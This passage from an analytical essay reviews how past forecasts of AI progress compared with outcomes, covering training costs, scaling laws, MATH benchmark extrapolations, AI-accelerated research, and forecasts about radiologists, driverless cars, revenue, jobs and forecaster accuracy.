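Actual spending passed that range about five years early. *Grok 4 was one of the most expensive AI models to train* gives Epoch AI's estimate that xAI spent around $490 million training Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4. The true record may be higher, because outsiders can estimate a cost only when a company reveals enough about a model.

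Companies' total budgets have grown even further beyond the tournament's forecasts for a single run. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That sum covers much more than one training run, but at that rate the company spends $180 million in less than two days.

Some people who expected faster growth were also wrong. Planned Obsolescence predicted in 2023 that the largest run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025, about twice the highest known figure. Fortune (2024) published an Epoch AI projection that the hardware for the costliest run would reach $140 billion by 2030, though Epoch AI's Jaime Sevilla called it "a naive extrapolation based on historical data". The projection also counts the full price of chips that a company can reuse for other work, so it would exceed the XPT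 figures even if both groups expected the same training runs. But it is roughly a thousand times higher, and the difference in accounting can explain only part of that gap.

Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute compared the XPT forecasts with the inputs to an Epoch AI model of when AI might transform the economy. In the table, "transformative AI" means AI that raises world output at least 15% above its previous record within a year. The XPT growth rates for 2024 to 2050 run from the groups' low to high forecasts, and Epoch AI's are an 80% range based on past trends.

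| | Superforecasters | XPT experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) | $60 million (2023) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% | 34% to 91.4% |
| Model's median year for transformative AI | 2065 | 2052 | 2036 |

The experts' figure for 2024 was reasonable, but they expected spending to grow too slowly after that. Changing the growth rate of spending altered the model's result more than changing any other input, though only slightly more than changing the rate at which algorithms improve. But wrong beliefs about spending can't explain all of the superforecasters' caution. With the superforecasters' own inputs, the model produced a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while their own forecast was 3.75%.

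The "experts" in this comparison included general specialists in existential risk, and about a third worked in neither existential risk nor AI. Debate made the experts' forecasts on this question worse. A reader of the tournament's full report noted in a comment on the Planned Obsolescence post that they had started with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after discussion.

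### Why the low spending forecasts seemed reasonable

Several XPT teams found that recent training costs had been flat. One wrote that the price of the largest training run had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Another noted that GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, whereas the trend measured in 2018 implied that a run would cost $200 million to $1.5 billion by 2021.

The plateau in record training compute was real, but it was a misleading guide to language models. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so it used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier. Yet it was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. AlphaGo Zero had used an unusually large amount of compute for its time, so the record across all of AI hardly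 moved while language models caught up. A forecaster who followed only language models would have seen rapid growth throughout.

Other teams argued from incentives. They thought easy money might be ending, or that researchers had been showing off and companies would soon "come to their senses". Some expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to hold costs down, but competition pushed companies to buy more compute for better models instead of spending less on the same ones. At least one team did cite strong competition between "players with deep pockets" as a reason for a higher forecast.

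One argument for forecasting low spending came from a misreading of new research. In early 2022, DeepMind found that recent language models were too large for the amount of text they had trained on. It trained a smaller model, Chinchilla, on much more text and got better results. Some XPT teams concluded that companies would stop building larger models and that training would need less compute in the near term. But Chinchilla used as much compute as the larger model it beat. The research showed how to divide a compute budget between model size and training text, which gave companies a reason to spend more because each dollar now produced better results.

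The same teams had a better argument about data. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model four times as large would need 5.6 trillion tokens, and forecasters doubted that enough good text existed. The supply of text was a real constraint, but it didn't stop training compute from growing. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 850 times as many as training Chinchilla.

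### How far error falls

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the actual next token. A model that always gave the actual next token a 5% probability would have a loss of about 3.0.

A scaling law is a measured formula for how the loss falls as model size, data and compute grow. In its simplest form, for compute, it is a power law:

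L = a·C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that b was about 0.05. Ten times as much compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a fall of 11%. If compute grows 10,000-fold, Epoch AI's figure for the leading language models since 2020, a loss of 3.0 falls to about 1.9, and the typical probability of the right token rises from 5% to 15%.

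Each further 11% reduction in loss takes ten times as much compute as the last, so forecasters who accept the same scaling law can be optimistic or pessimistic depending on how much they expect spending to grow. A forecaster who expects constant budgets will predict almost no progress from scale, while one who expects compute to grow fivefold a year will predict that the loss falls by about 8% annually.

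Researchers had found much of this pattern before 2020. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained networks on progressively larger portions of standard datasets for translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition. The work took about 50 years of processor time. In all four fields, error fell as a power of the amount of data. For language models, the exponents were between −0.06 and −0.09, so ten times as much text cut the loss by 13% to 19%. A better network design lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper.

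Kaplan and colleagues extended the pattern to model size and compute in January 2020, four months before OpenAI introduced GPT-3. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The researchers saw no sign of flattening at the top of the range, but noted that the trends must flatten eventually because loss can't fall to zero.

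Kaplan and colleagues were wrong about how to use more compute. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla, and found that model size and text should grow by about the same factor, roughly 3.2. Kaplan and colleagues had mostly used smaller models. They had also set every run to the same training schedule, which made short runs look worse than necessary and so made extra text look less valuable.

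Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a fuller formula, with N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. Adding parameters shrinks only the second term, so a company that builds ever larger models without adding text will eventually gain very little. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, the result that surprised Hypermind's forecasters in June 2022. This was more than seven points above Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same compute. Someone who forecast spending perfectly would still have missed this gain, because it came from dividing the same compute better between parameters and text.

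By 2023, a laboratory could predict a model's loss very accurately. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI closely predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, from a scaling law fitted to runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

### What a reader could have known before 2020

By the end of 2019, an outsider could have read that language models improved steadily with more text, that the compute behind the largest AI systems had been growing about tenfold a year, and that GPT-2 had picked up several skills without special training. In 2018, OpenAI had warned against being confident that the growth in compute would stop soon. It noted that the largest runs used hardware costing only millions of dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware.

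Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, also argued for betting on scale in his March 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had beaten methods built on human knowledge of a subject. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had repeatedly written their own understanding into their programs. This helped for a while, but simpler methods using much more computation eventually overtook these programs. Sutton concluded that researchers should concentrate on search and learning, the two methods that keep improving as computing power grows.

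The essay was incomplete as a forecast. It gave no dates, and Sutton chose its examples of success in hindsight. It also barely covered cheap design changes, such as the transformer, that made the later spending worthwhile. But it was right about the general direction of progress at a time when many language researchers still expected to need built-in linguistic structure.

Some things were unknowable from the published work. Hestness and colleagues had trained their word models on at most 40% of a billion-word dataset, so anyone extending the curve to the whole web was guessing. Nobody had shown that companies would pay for a training run on that scale. A reader who correctly predicted an 11% fall in loss would still not have known whether the improved model could write a working program. A careful reader in 2019 had good reason to give rapid progress a substantial chance, but not to predict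 a precise timetable.

### The MATH extrapolation

The MATH benchmark shows how wrong an estimate of abilities can be even when the data behind it are sound. Hendrycks and colleagues tested versions of GPT-2 with between 0.1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. The smallest answered 5.4% of the problems correctly and the largest 6.9%, a gain of 1.5 points for a fifteenfold increase in size. If every tenfold increase adds the same number of points, that is about 1.3 points each time. Reaching 40% would then require another 33 points, or about 26 more tenfold increases, for a total of roughly 10³⁵ parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues called that impractical and therefore concluded that large gains would need new algorithms.

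Google's Minerva passed 40% the following year with 5.4 × 10¹¹ parameters. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, started from PaLM, an existing Google general-purpose language model, and trained it further on a collection built around 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and scientific papers. They preserved the formulas, which ordinary web processing often strips out. Before each test problem, they showed the model four worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning before answering.

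Finally, they had the model attempt each problem 64 times and took the most common answer. This helps because a problem usually has only one right answer but many possible wrong ones, so correct attempts are more likely than wrong ones to give the same answer.

The table shows how much each change added. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

| System | MATH score | Odds | Odds multiplied by |
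|---|---|---|---|
| Previous record | 6.9% | 0.07 | – |
| PaLM, without the extra mathematical training | 8.8% | 0.10 | 1.3 |
| Minerva, one attempt per problem | 33.6% | 0.51 | 5.2 |
| Minerva, most common of 64 answers | 50.3% | 1.01 | 2.0 |

The trend in size had held up quite well. Extending the straight line to PaLM's 540 billion parameters gives about 10%, slightly more than PaLM scored. The comparison is rough because the GPT-2 models had received special mathematical training and PaLM had not. But most of the surprise clearly came from changes in factors that the trend had held fixed. A version of Minerva with only 8 billion parameters scored 14.1% with a single attempt, beating PaLM, a general model more than 60 times its size.

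The 2021 paper already contained evidence for the largest of these changes. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a model with 0.1 billion parameters on their own collection of mathematical exercises, and it did about as well as a model 130 times larger that had not trained on them. The natural next step was to train a very large model similarly, but OpenAI's service did not allow it.

Their other clue was misleading. When they asked GPT-2 to write out a solution before answering, its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%, probably because one early mistake led to others. They suggested that this might reverse once models made fewer mistakes, and Minerva's method included written reasoning. A technique that fails on a weak model can work on a stronger one, so the methods that fail today are a poor guide to what will work in two years.

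### Why a low percentage misleads

Hypermind's crowd forecast that the MATH score would rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, which would have roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer, from 0.074 to 0.145. The score actually rose to 50.3%, which multiplied the odds by about 14, or almost four doublings. Measured this way, the crowd expected progress but still badly underestimated it.

Odds are useful here because a benchmark score can't go below 0% or above 100%, so progress usually follows an S-shaped curve, which is slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again near the top. Suppose a model starts at 2% and each new version doubles the odds of a right answer. If someone forecasts later scores by drawing a straight line through the first two, the forecasts will soon be far too low.

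| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds double each time | 2% | 4% | 8% | 14% | 25% | 40% | 57% |
| Straight line through the first two | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 14% |

Problems with several steps produce this kind of curve. A model that gets each step right 75% of the time will solve about 6% of ten-step problems. At 90% per step it will solve 35%, and at 95% it will solve 60%. A modest improvement on single steps therefore raises the score on whole problems tenfold.

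In his early LEAP forecasts, Todd made the straight-line mistake of treating a rise from 2% to 4% like one from 10% to 12%. The first roughly doubles the odds, while the second raises them by less than a quarter. He writes that he corrected this by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterward.

The MATH extrapolation would still have been far off if it had used odds. If each tenfold increase in size raises the odds as much as it did among the GPT-2 models, a score of 40% requires about 10¹⁹ parameters, which is far fewer than 10³⁵ but still about 20 million times as many as Minerva had. The straight line made the error worse, but the forecast would have been badly wrong on any scale because it left out better data and methods. FrontierMath's jump from 40% to 94% was also extraordinary in terms of odds, which rose more than 23-fold.

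### AI that speeds up AI research

Most forecasts assume that research will continue at about its present speed, an assumption that began to fail in 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not be surprising. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI helping with the research, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone.

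If progress runs at twice its old pace, an ability that the old trend put two years away will arrive in one. If better AI then speeds up research further, the ability will arrive even sooner. Todd also says he gave too little weight to further acceleration.

The estimate surprised even Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who had built their forecasts around this effect. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model's forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 at under 4%. By their calculation, AI's contribution was now five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario, although other developments had been somewhat behind it. All of them now expect that in 2027 a company will be able to replace all its human researchers with AI without losing anything, unless developers deliberately slow down.

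The evidence comes from one company, and outsiders can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* covers well-specified tasks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The range of 1.3 to 3 is also wide. If the true figure is near the low end, the acceleration is modest and the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts too far.

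AI assistance probably explains little about the older forecasting errors. Lifland and colleagues also tried a version of their model in which AI sped up progress only 1.2-fold in May 2026. If the effect was that small so recently, it must have been negligible in 2016 or 2021. Progress can also accelerate for other reasons. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without this training had been improving by six points a year.

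### Telling when a trend will break

Forecasters have also erred by extending trends. In July 2018, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) extrapolated the growth in training compute that OpenAI had measured and projected a training run of about 13 million petaflop/s-days by early 2022. Grok 4, released more than three years after that date, used less than half as much. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a congressional hearing that the company expected the growth to continue for five years with existing hardware, but it slowed almost at once.

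Carey showed in advance that the growth would become too expensive to last. The compute used in the largest run was growing tenfold a year, while the price of computation was falling tenfold only every four to twelve years. The cost of the largest run was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. If a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, it would reach that limit in roughly four years. A government willing to spend $200 billion, or about 1% of US GDP, would reach its limit in five or six. Much cheaper specialized chips might extend the growth by another three or four years.

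The same arithmetic can be applied to the present trend. Epoch AI finds that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, they would rise from $490 million in mid-2025 to Carey's $200 billion limit in about 2030, so the trend could continue for a few more years but not for decades. The supply of chips also limits growth. The leading laboratories have been able to expand faster than the world's total stock of AI chips because, as Epoch AI points out, other organizations use much of it. Once the laboratories hold most of the chips, they will be able to grow only as fast as chip production, so their growth will slow unless production speeds up.

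The MATH forecast also extended far beyond the range of its data. Hendrycks and colleagues had measured little more than one tenfold increase in model size, and they extended the line by 26 more tenfold increases. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss across a gap of at least 1,000-fold in compute, but it used a series of runs that followed a well-tested curve and kept the same training method throughout. Hendrycks and colleagues made their forecast conditional, writing "if trends continue", and used the enormous number it produced as evidence that someone would have to change the method. A forecaster could have taken that number as a reason to ask which changes were still untried.

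A trend that depends on many people's choices is weaker evidence than one that depends on how networks learn. The XPT teams that saw flat costs were extrapolating from a few years of corporate decisions, which any company with enough money could change in a single budget. They would have done better to ask whether a larger training run would pay for itself. Questions like these can show that a trend is fragile, but not always when it will break or in which direction. Carey's arithmetic put an upper limit on the growth of compute, and he warned that growth could stop sooner, but the arithmetic didn't show that the compute record would barely move for the next few years and then start climbing again.

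## Forecasts about robots, driverless cars, jobs and adoption

Forecasters underestimated progress in language but overestimated it in some other areas, and any explanation of the first error has to be consistent with the second. If AI researchers had just been cautious, they would have underestimated progress in every area. If they had discounted every AI promise because earlier ones had failed, they would have been wrong about essays and theorems but right about driverless cars. Forecasts about medicine, driving and employment can therefore help test the causes proposed so far.

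### Radiologists

At a 2016 conference in Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage, including Richard Sutton, objected.

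Those ten years have now passed, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in that time. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026, employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days.

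Gans distinguishes between Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from images and his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice was clearly bad, while the prediction was partly right but too early. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that a 2017 model detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and that American regulators have since cleared more than 700 radiology models. But most of these models look for a single finding in one type of image, and their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton later conceded that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and expected change too soon.

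Better models would not have eliminated the job either. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. One reader of the article objected that this average includes teaching, hands-on procedures and meals, so the share is probably higher for a typical radiologist. Insurance rules also protect the job. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone.

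Faster reading can also increase demand for scans. In the early 2000s, American hospitals replaced film with digital systems, which made radiologists more productive. Doctors responded by ordering more scans, and imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

Sources disagree about whether demand for imaging is still rising. A 2026 article in JAMA Health Forum argued that falling use of imaging had allowed the country to manage without more radiologists. *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports a rebuttal that the article relied on data ending in 2016, and that workloads have since reached record highs. If the rebuttal is right, growing demand could be hiding a good deal of labor saved by AI, and the number of radiologists is weak evidence of what AI can do.

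Gans takes the survival of radiologists as evidence that AI will not displace people generally, because radiology looked like one of the jobs most at risk. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* disputes this. One good reason to doubt Gans's argument is that the payment and insurance rules protect radiologists, and few other occupations have such protection. In content moderation, for example, machines make 94% of Facebook's decisions about removing content and 98% of Instagram's.

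### Driverless cars

Car and technology companies missed their target dates for driverless cars by years. In 2015, Wang Jin of the Chinese company Baidu said it would be selling driverless cars to consumers by 2020, according to Gizmodo Australia's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?* In 2016, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft expected most of its rides to be in autonomous cars within five years. Motor Authority's *Private car ownership a thing of the past by 2025* also reports that BMW was promising a fully autonomous car by 2021, and that Ford was promising one without a steering wheel or pedals. In 2019, Elon Musk was "very confident" that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the streets by 2020, according to the journalist Noor Al-Sibai.

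Like other collections of failed predictions, these examples are weak evidence about researchers, and the executives had products to sell. Brooks, a skeptic, made more accurate forecasts.

Driverless taxis have nevertheless become a real business. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. By October 2026 it was operating in 15 American cities. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that it completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier. From July to September, its cars there had 201 collisions in 33.3 million miles, counting even minor contact.

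The cars can evidently drive without anyone at the wheel, but it is less clear that they can do it cheaply. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. In California, Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles that quarter without a passenger, and remote staff had to help a car about four times per 100 rides.

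### Truck drivers, shop workers and surgeons

The 2016 survey included questions about when machines would be able to do particular jobs. Grace and colleagues published the combined forecast dates, and AI Impacts lists the median answers to each version of the question.

| Occupation | Combined date for a 50% chance | Median when asked for a date | Median chance within ten years | Position in December 2026 |
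|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 2027 | 2026 | 50% | Probably somewhat late |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | 2029 | 30% | Not due |
| Surgeon | 2053 | 2046 | 5% | Not due |

For truck drivers, both forms of the question produced the same forecast, which was unusual in this survey. Robotaxis provide indirect evidence about whether it was right. Waymo stopped driving on freeways for more than two months in 2026, and freeways make up most of a long-distance truck's route. Its cars in California also needed remote help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. At that rate, a truck would need help two or three times on a 500-mile trip, although city streets and freeways present different problems. The forecast therefore looks too early, but perhaps only by a few years. The question was about whether automation was feasible, so an absence of driverless trucks on the road would not by itself show that the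 forecast was wrong.

Language models can answer many of a customer's questions, but shop workers also handle goods, and by 2023 AI had missed the forecast for folding laundry. Human surgeons are still needed in 2026, as respondents who gave probabilities expected. They put the chance of automating surgeons' work at 50% only after 50 years, in 2066.

### Why language came first

People had already put an enormous amount of writing online for their own reasons, and it contains examples of what a language model has to produce. Nobody had made a comparable record of how hard fingers press on a shirt while folding it, so robotics companies have to collect such data by running robots or recording people. Radiology falls between the two, because hospitals hold many scans but developers need clear images with a confirmed diagnosis, which usually requires two or three experts to agree or a laboratory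 result. About 60% of radiology models concentrate on stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer, partly because rarer conditions provide too few examples.

Mistakes are a bigger obstacle for driverless cars than scarce data, since Waymo's fleet covers tens of millions of miles every few months. Nick Rogers, then head of engineering at Jaguar Land Rover, thought developers could get 80% of the way very quickly. But once the car is in charge, he said in Autocar's *When will self-driving cars be a reality?*, "the only answer is zero accidents". If a system handles 99.9% of difficult situations correctly and a trip contains 100 of them, it will complete 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, of trips without a mistake. That would be an excellent benchmark score, but one trip in ten would include an error that might injure someone. A car also can't attempt a junction 64 times, as Minerva could with a mathematics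 problem.

Even after a machine can do the work, getting permission to use it and reorganizing around it take more time. California's regulator approved Waymo's expansion to Sacramento and San Diego only in August 2026. In American medicine, a company that retrains an approved model has to get it approved again.

Even widespread use doesn't guarantee a benefit. In 1998, American regulators approved software for spotting breast cancer on mammograms, and by 2010 clinicians were using it on about 74% of them. Yet in a study of 43 clinics, the seven that adopted it performed 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* that modern detection tools can also slow radiologists down, because somebody has to check which detections are false.

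These differences explain how the same people could underestimate progress on language and overestimate it on physical work. A researcher who had watched neural networks master image recognition might have expected similar progress everywhere, without allowing for how much data was available for each task or how serious errors would be. But this explanation was easier to construct once the results were known, and it doesn't account for every wrong forecast. AI also fell short of the forecast for Angry Birds, even though a program can play the game millions of times without risk to anyone.

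### Revenue, users and AI-assisted work

A new language model needs no new roads or hospital equipment, and anyone with a browser can try it. Forecasters who expected companies to be slow to pay for AI greatly underestimated revenue, as the table shows. Annualized revenue is a company's recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents: $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
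| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI, end of 2025 | Most LEAP forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

AI Digest's survey gave respondents an outdated revenue figure as their starting point. It listed the three companies' annualized revenue as $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI puts their annualized revenue at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The outdated figure accounts for only a small part of the respondents' error. Many expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

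Even people who had predicted benchmark scores fairly well forecast only about half the real revenue. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did. Todd, who supplies the other three comparisons in the table, forecast $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026, but thinks this may prove too high.

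The forecast for AI-assisted work was much closer. The outcome was only 1.7 percentage points higher, although that is more than 40% above the forecast in relative terms. AI Digest did not ask about the number of users, which has reached 1 billion for Google's Gemini app alone, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). User counts include occasional users, so they can be very large even if AI assists with a small share of all work.

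### Employment and economic growth

Most forecasters expected little effect from AI on total employment or GDP by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, reports that they were right. This is a modest success, because a large economy usually changes little over a year or two.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual GDP growth of only 2.5%, compared with about 2% in typical official and private forecasts. On average, economists gave a 61% chance to at least "moderate" progress, which included robotaxis able to drive anywhere people can. They expected slow adoption, an aging population and shortages of infrastructure to limit the effect on growth.

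AI may already be affecting particular groups of workers. One study that Karger and colleagues review found a 13% relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar decline among young workers, but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. Neither result contradicts the forecast of little overall effect. That forecast also doesn't disprove the suggestion Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years.

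### Whether organizations set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a general explanation for this pattern. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what models can do. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

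Radiology supports them, since payment rules, insurance and the rest of a doctor's job would slow automation even if software read every scan perfectly. Models have also solved mathematical problems while employment has stayed near normal, which supports them too. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, similarly said that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict but become useful only at the slower pace the skeptics predict.

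Revenue is the best evidence against this view. Customers increased their spending almost fivefold in a year, which organizations that change slowly would not normally do. But revenue doesn't measure how much customers benefit. Hospitals, for example, paid for breast-cancer software that didn't find more cancer. Similarly, a company can buy AI subscriptions for all its staff in a week and take years to reorganize their work.

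Adoption also sometimes looks slow because the AI isn't yet capable enough. Hospitals have good reason to keep radiologists while most models detect one condition at a time, and Waymo's cars still need remote help. In such cases, better AI would speed up adoption, and forecasters who assumed that today's slow pace will continue would repeat the mistake researchers made about language models.

Karger and colleagues asked what would follow if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, economists forecast GDP growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55%, and attributed about half the decline to AI. Experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they expected different effects from very capable AI, and less because they expected it to arrive at different times.

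## How much weight to give whose forecasts

A government or company planning for AI has to decide whose forecasts to use before it can know which are right. It can choose among professors, superforecasters, the crowd on a forecasting platform and the people who build AI, and it also has to decide whether to adjust their forecasts. Several of these groups have answered the same questions, which allows a fairer comparison than setting one group's best forecast beside another's worst.

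### Experts, superforecasters and crowds

Superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate on the 38 resolved questions of the 2022 tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the gap between an average forecaster and one who does worse than 97% of the others.

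Combining forecasts mattered much more than choosing between the two groups. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, enough to lift an average forecaster above about 84% of the others. But taking the median only cancels errors when some people guess too high and others too low. If nearly everyone expects too little from language models, the median will be too low as well. Both groups' medians were too cautious on all four AI outcomes.

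The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI, though not necessarily because they understood language models better. The experts also expected more progress on hydrogen and carbon removal, and there their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. People who specialize in a technology may simply expect more of it, which helps their accuracy when it advances quickly and hurts it when it stalls. A question about driverless cars, which resolves at the end of 2030, may help to separate knowledge from optimism. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by then, up from 0.27% in late 2024, while the median superforecaster expected 8%.

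Steinhardt ranked his own MATH and MMLU forecasts against those of four groups. He put himself and Metaculus's crowd level at the top, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters, and Hypermind's forecasters. The ranking is rough, partly because the XPT had asked about 2024 and 2030, and Steinhardt, writing in 2023, had to compare its forecasts with what Metaculus then expected. Hypermind came last because of MMLU, and he thought its second-year forecast on MATH was better than his own. Metaculus and Hypermind both draw heavily on people who aren't AI researchers, yet they finished at opposite ends of the ranking, so being a generalist is a poor guide to how well a forecaster will do.

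Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as the least accurate forecasters of AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He thinks AI experts did somewhat better but still underestimated it, and that company leaders came closest but were slightly too optimistic. In three of his own five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within his stated range, while the other two greatly underestimated progress. The leaders' place in this ranking is the least certain because they did not answer the panel's questions, so comparing them with the panel requires interpreting their essays and interviews.

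Superforecasters have since moved closer to the experts. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked its panel how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The gap between the two groups shrank by about half. By then the superforecasters also expected AGI slightly sooner, with a median of 2047 against 2050. A 2022 ranking of the two groups may already be out of date.

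A rule that extends the current trend needs no expertise, and no group in the XPT clearly beat it. On AI, trend rules did well when a long series of results was available and badly on a new benchmark with almost no history. In 2021, the record score on MATH had barely moved, so a trend rule would have done even worse than Hypermind's crowd. For METR's time horizons in 2026, a trend rule looks more accurate than LEAP's medians.

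### What a likelihood ratio of 65 is worth

The XPT's four AI outcomes make it possible to calculate how strongly the evidence favors the experts over the superforecasters. For each outcome, divide the probability that the experts gave to what happened by the probability that the superforecasters gave. The result is a likelihood ratio. If the outcomes are independent, the ratios can be multiplied:

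(21.4 / 9.3) × (25 / 7.2) × (43.5 / 20.1) × (8.6 / 2.3) ≈ 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

Someone who started with no preference between the two groups' views of AI would now favor the experts' view by 65 to 1, a probability of about 98.5%.

The four results should not be treated as independent. Multiplying the probabilities within each group would imply that the experts gave all four together a chance of about 1 in 500, and the superforecasters about 1 in 32,000. Neither group thought the chance was that low. An expert who learned that a model had done unexpectedly well on MATH would have raised their forecast for the Olympiad, since both involve competition mathematics, and probably their forecast for MMLU too.

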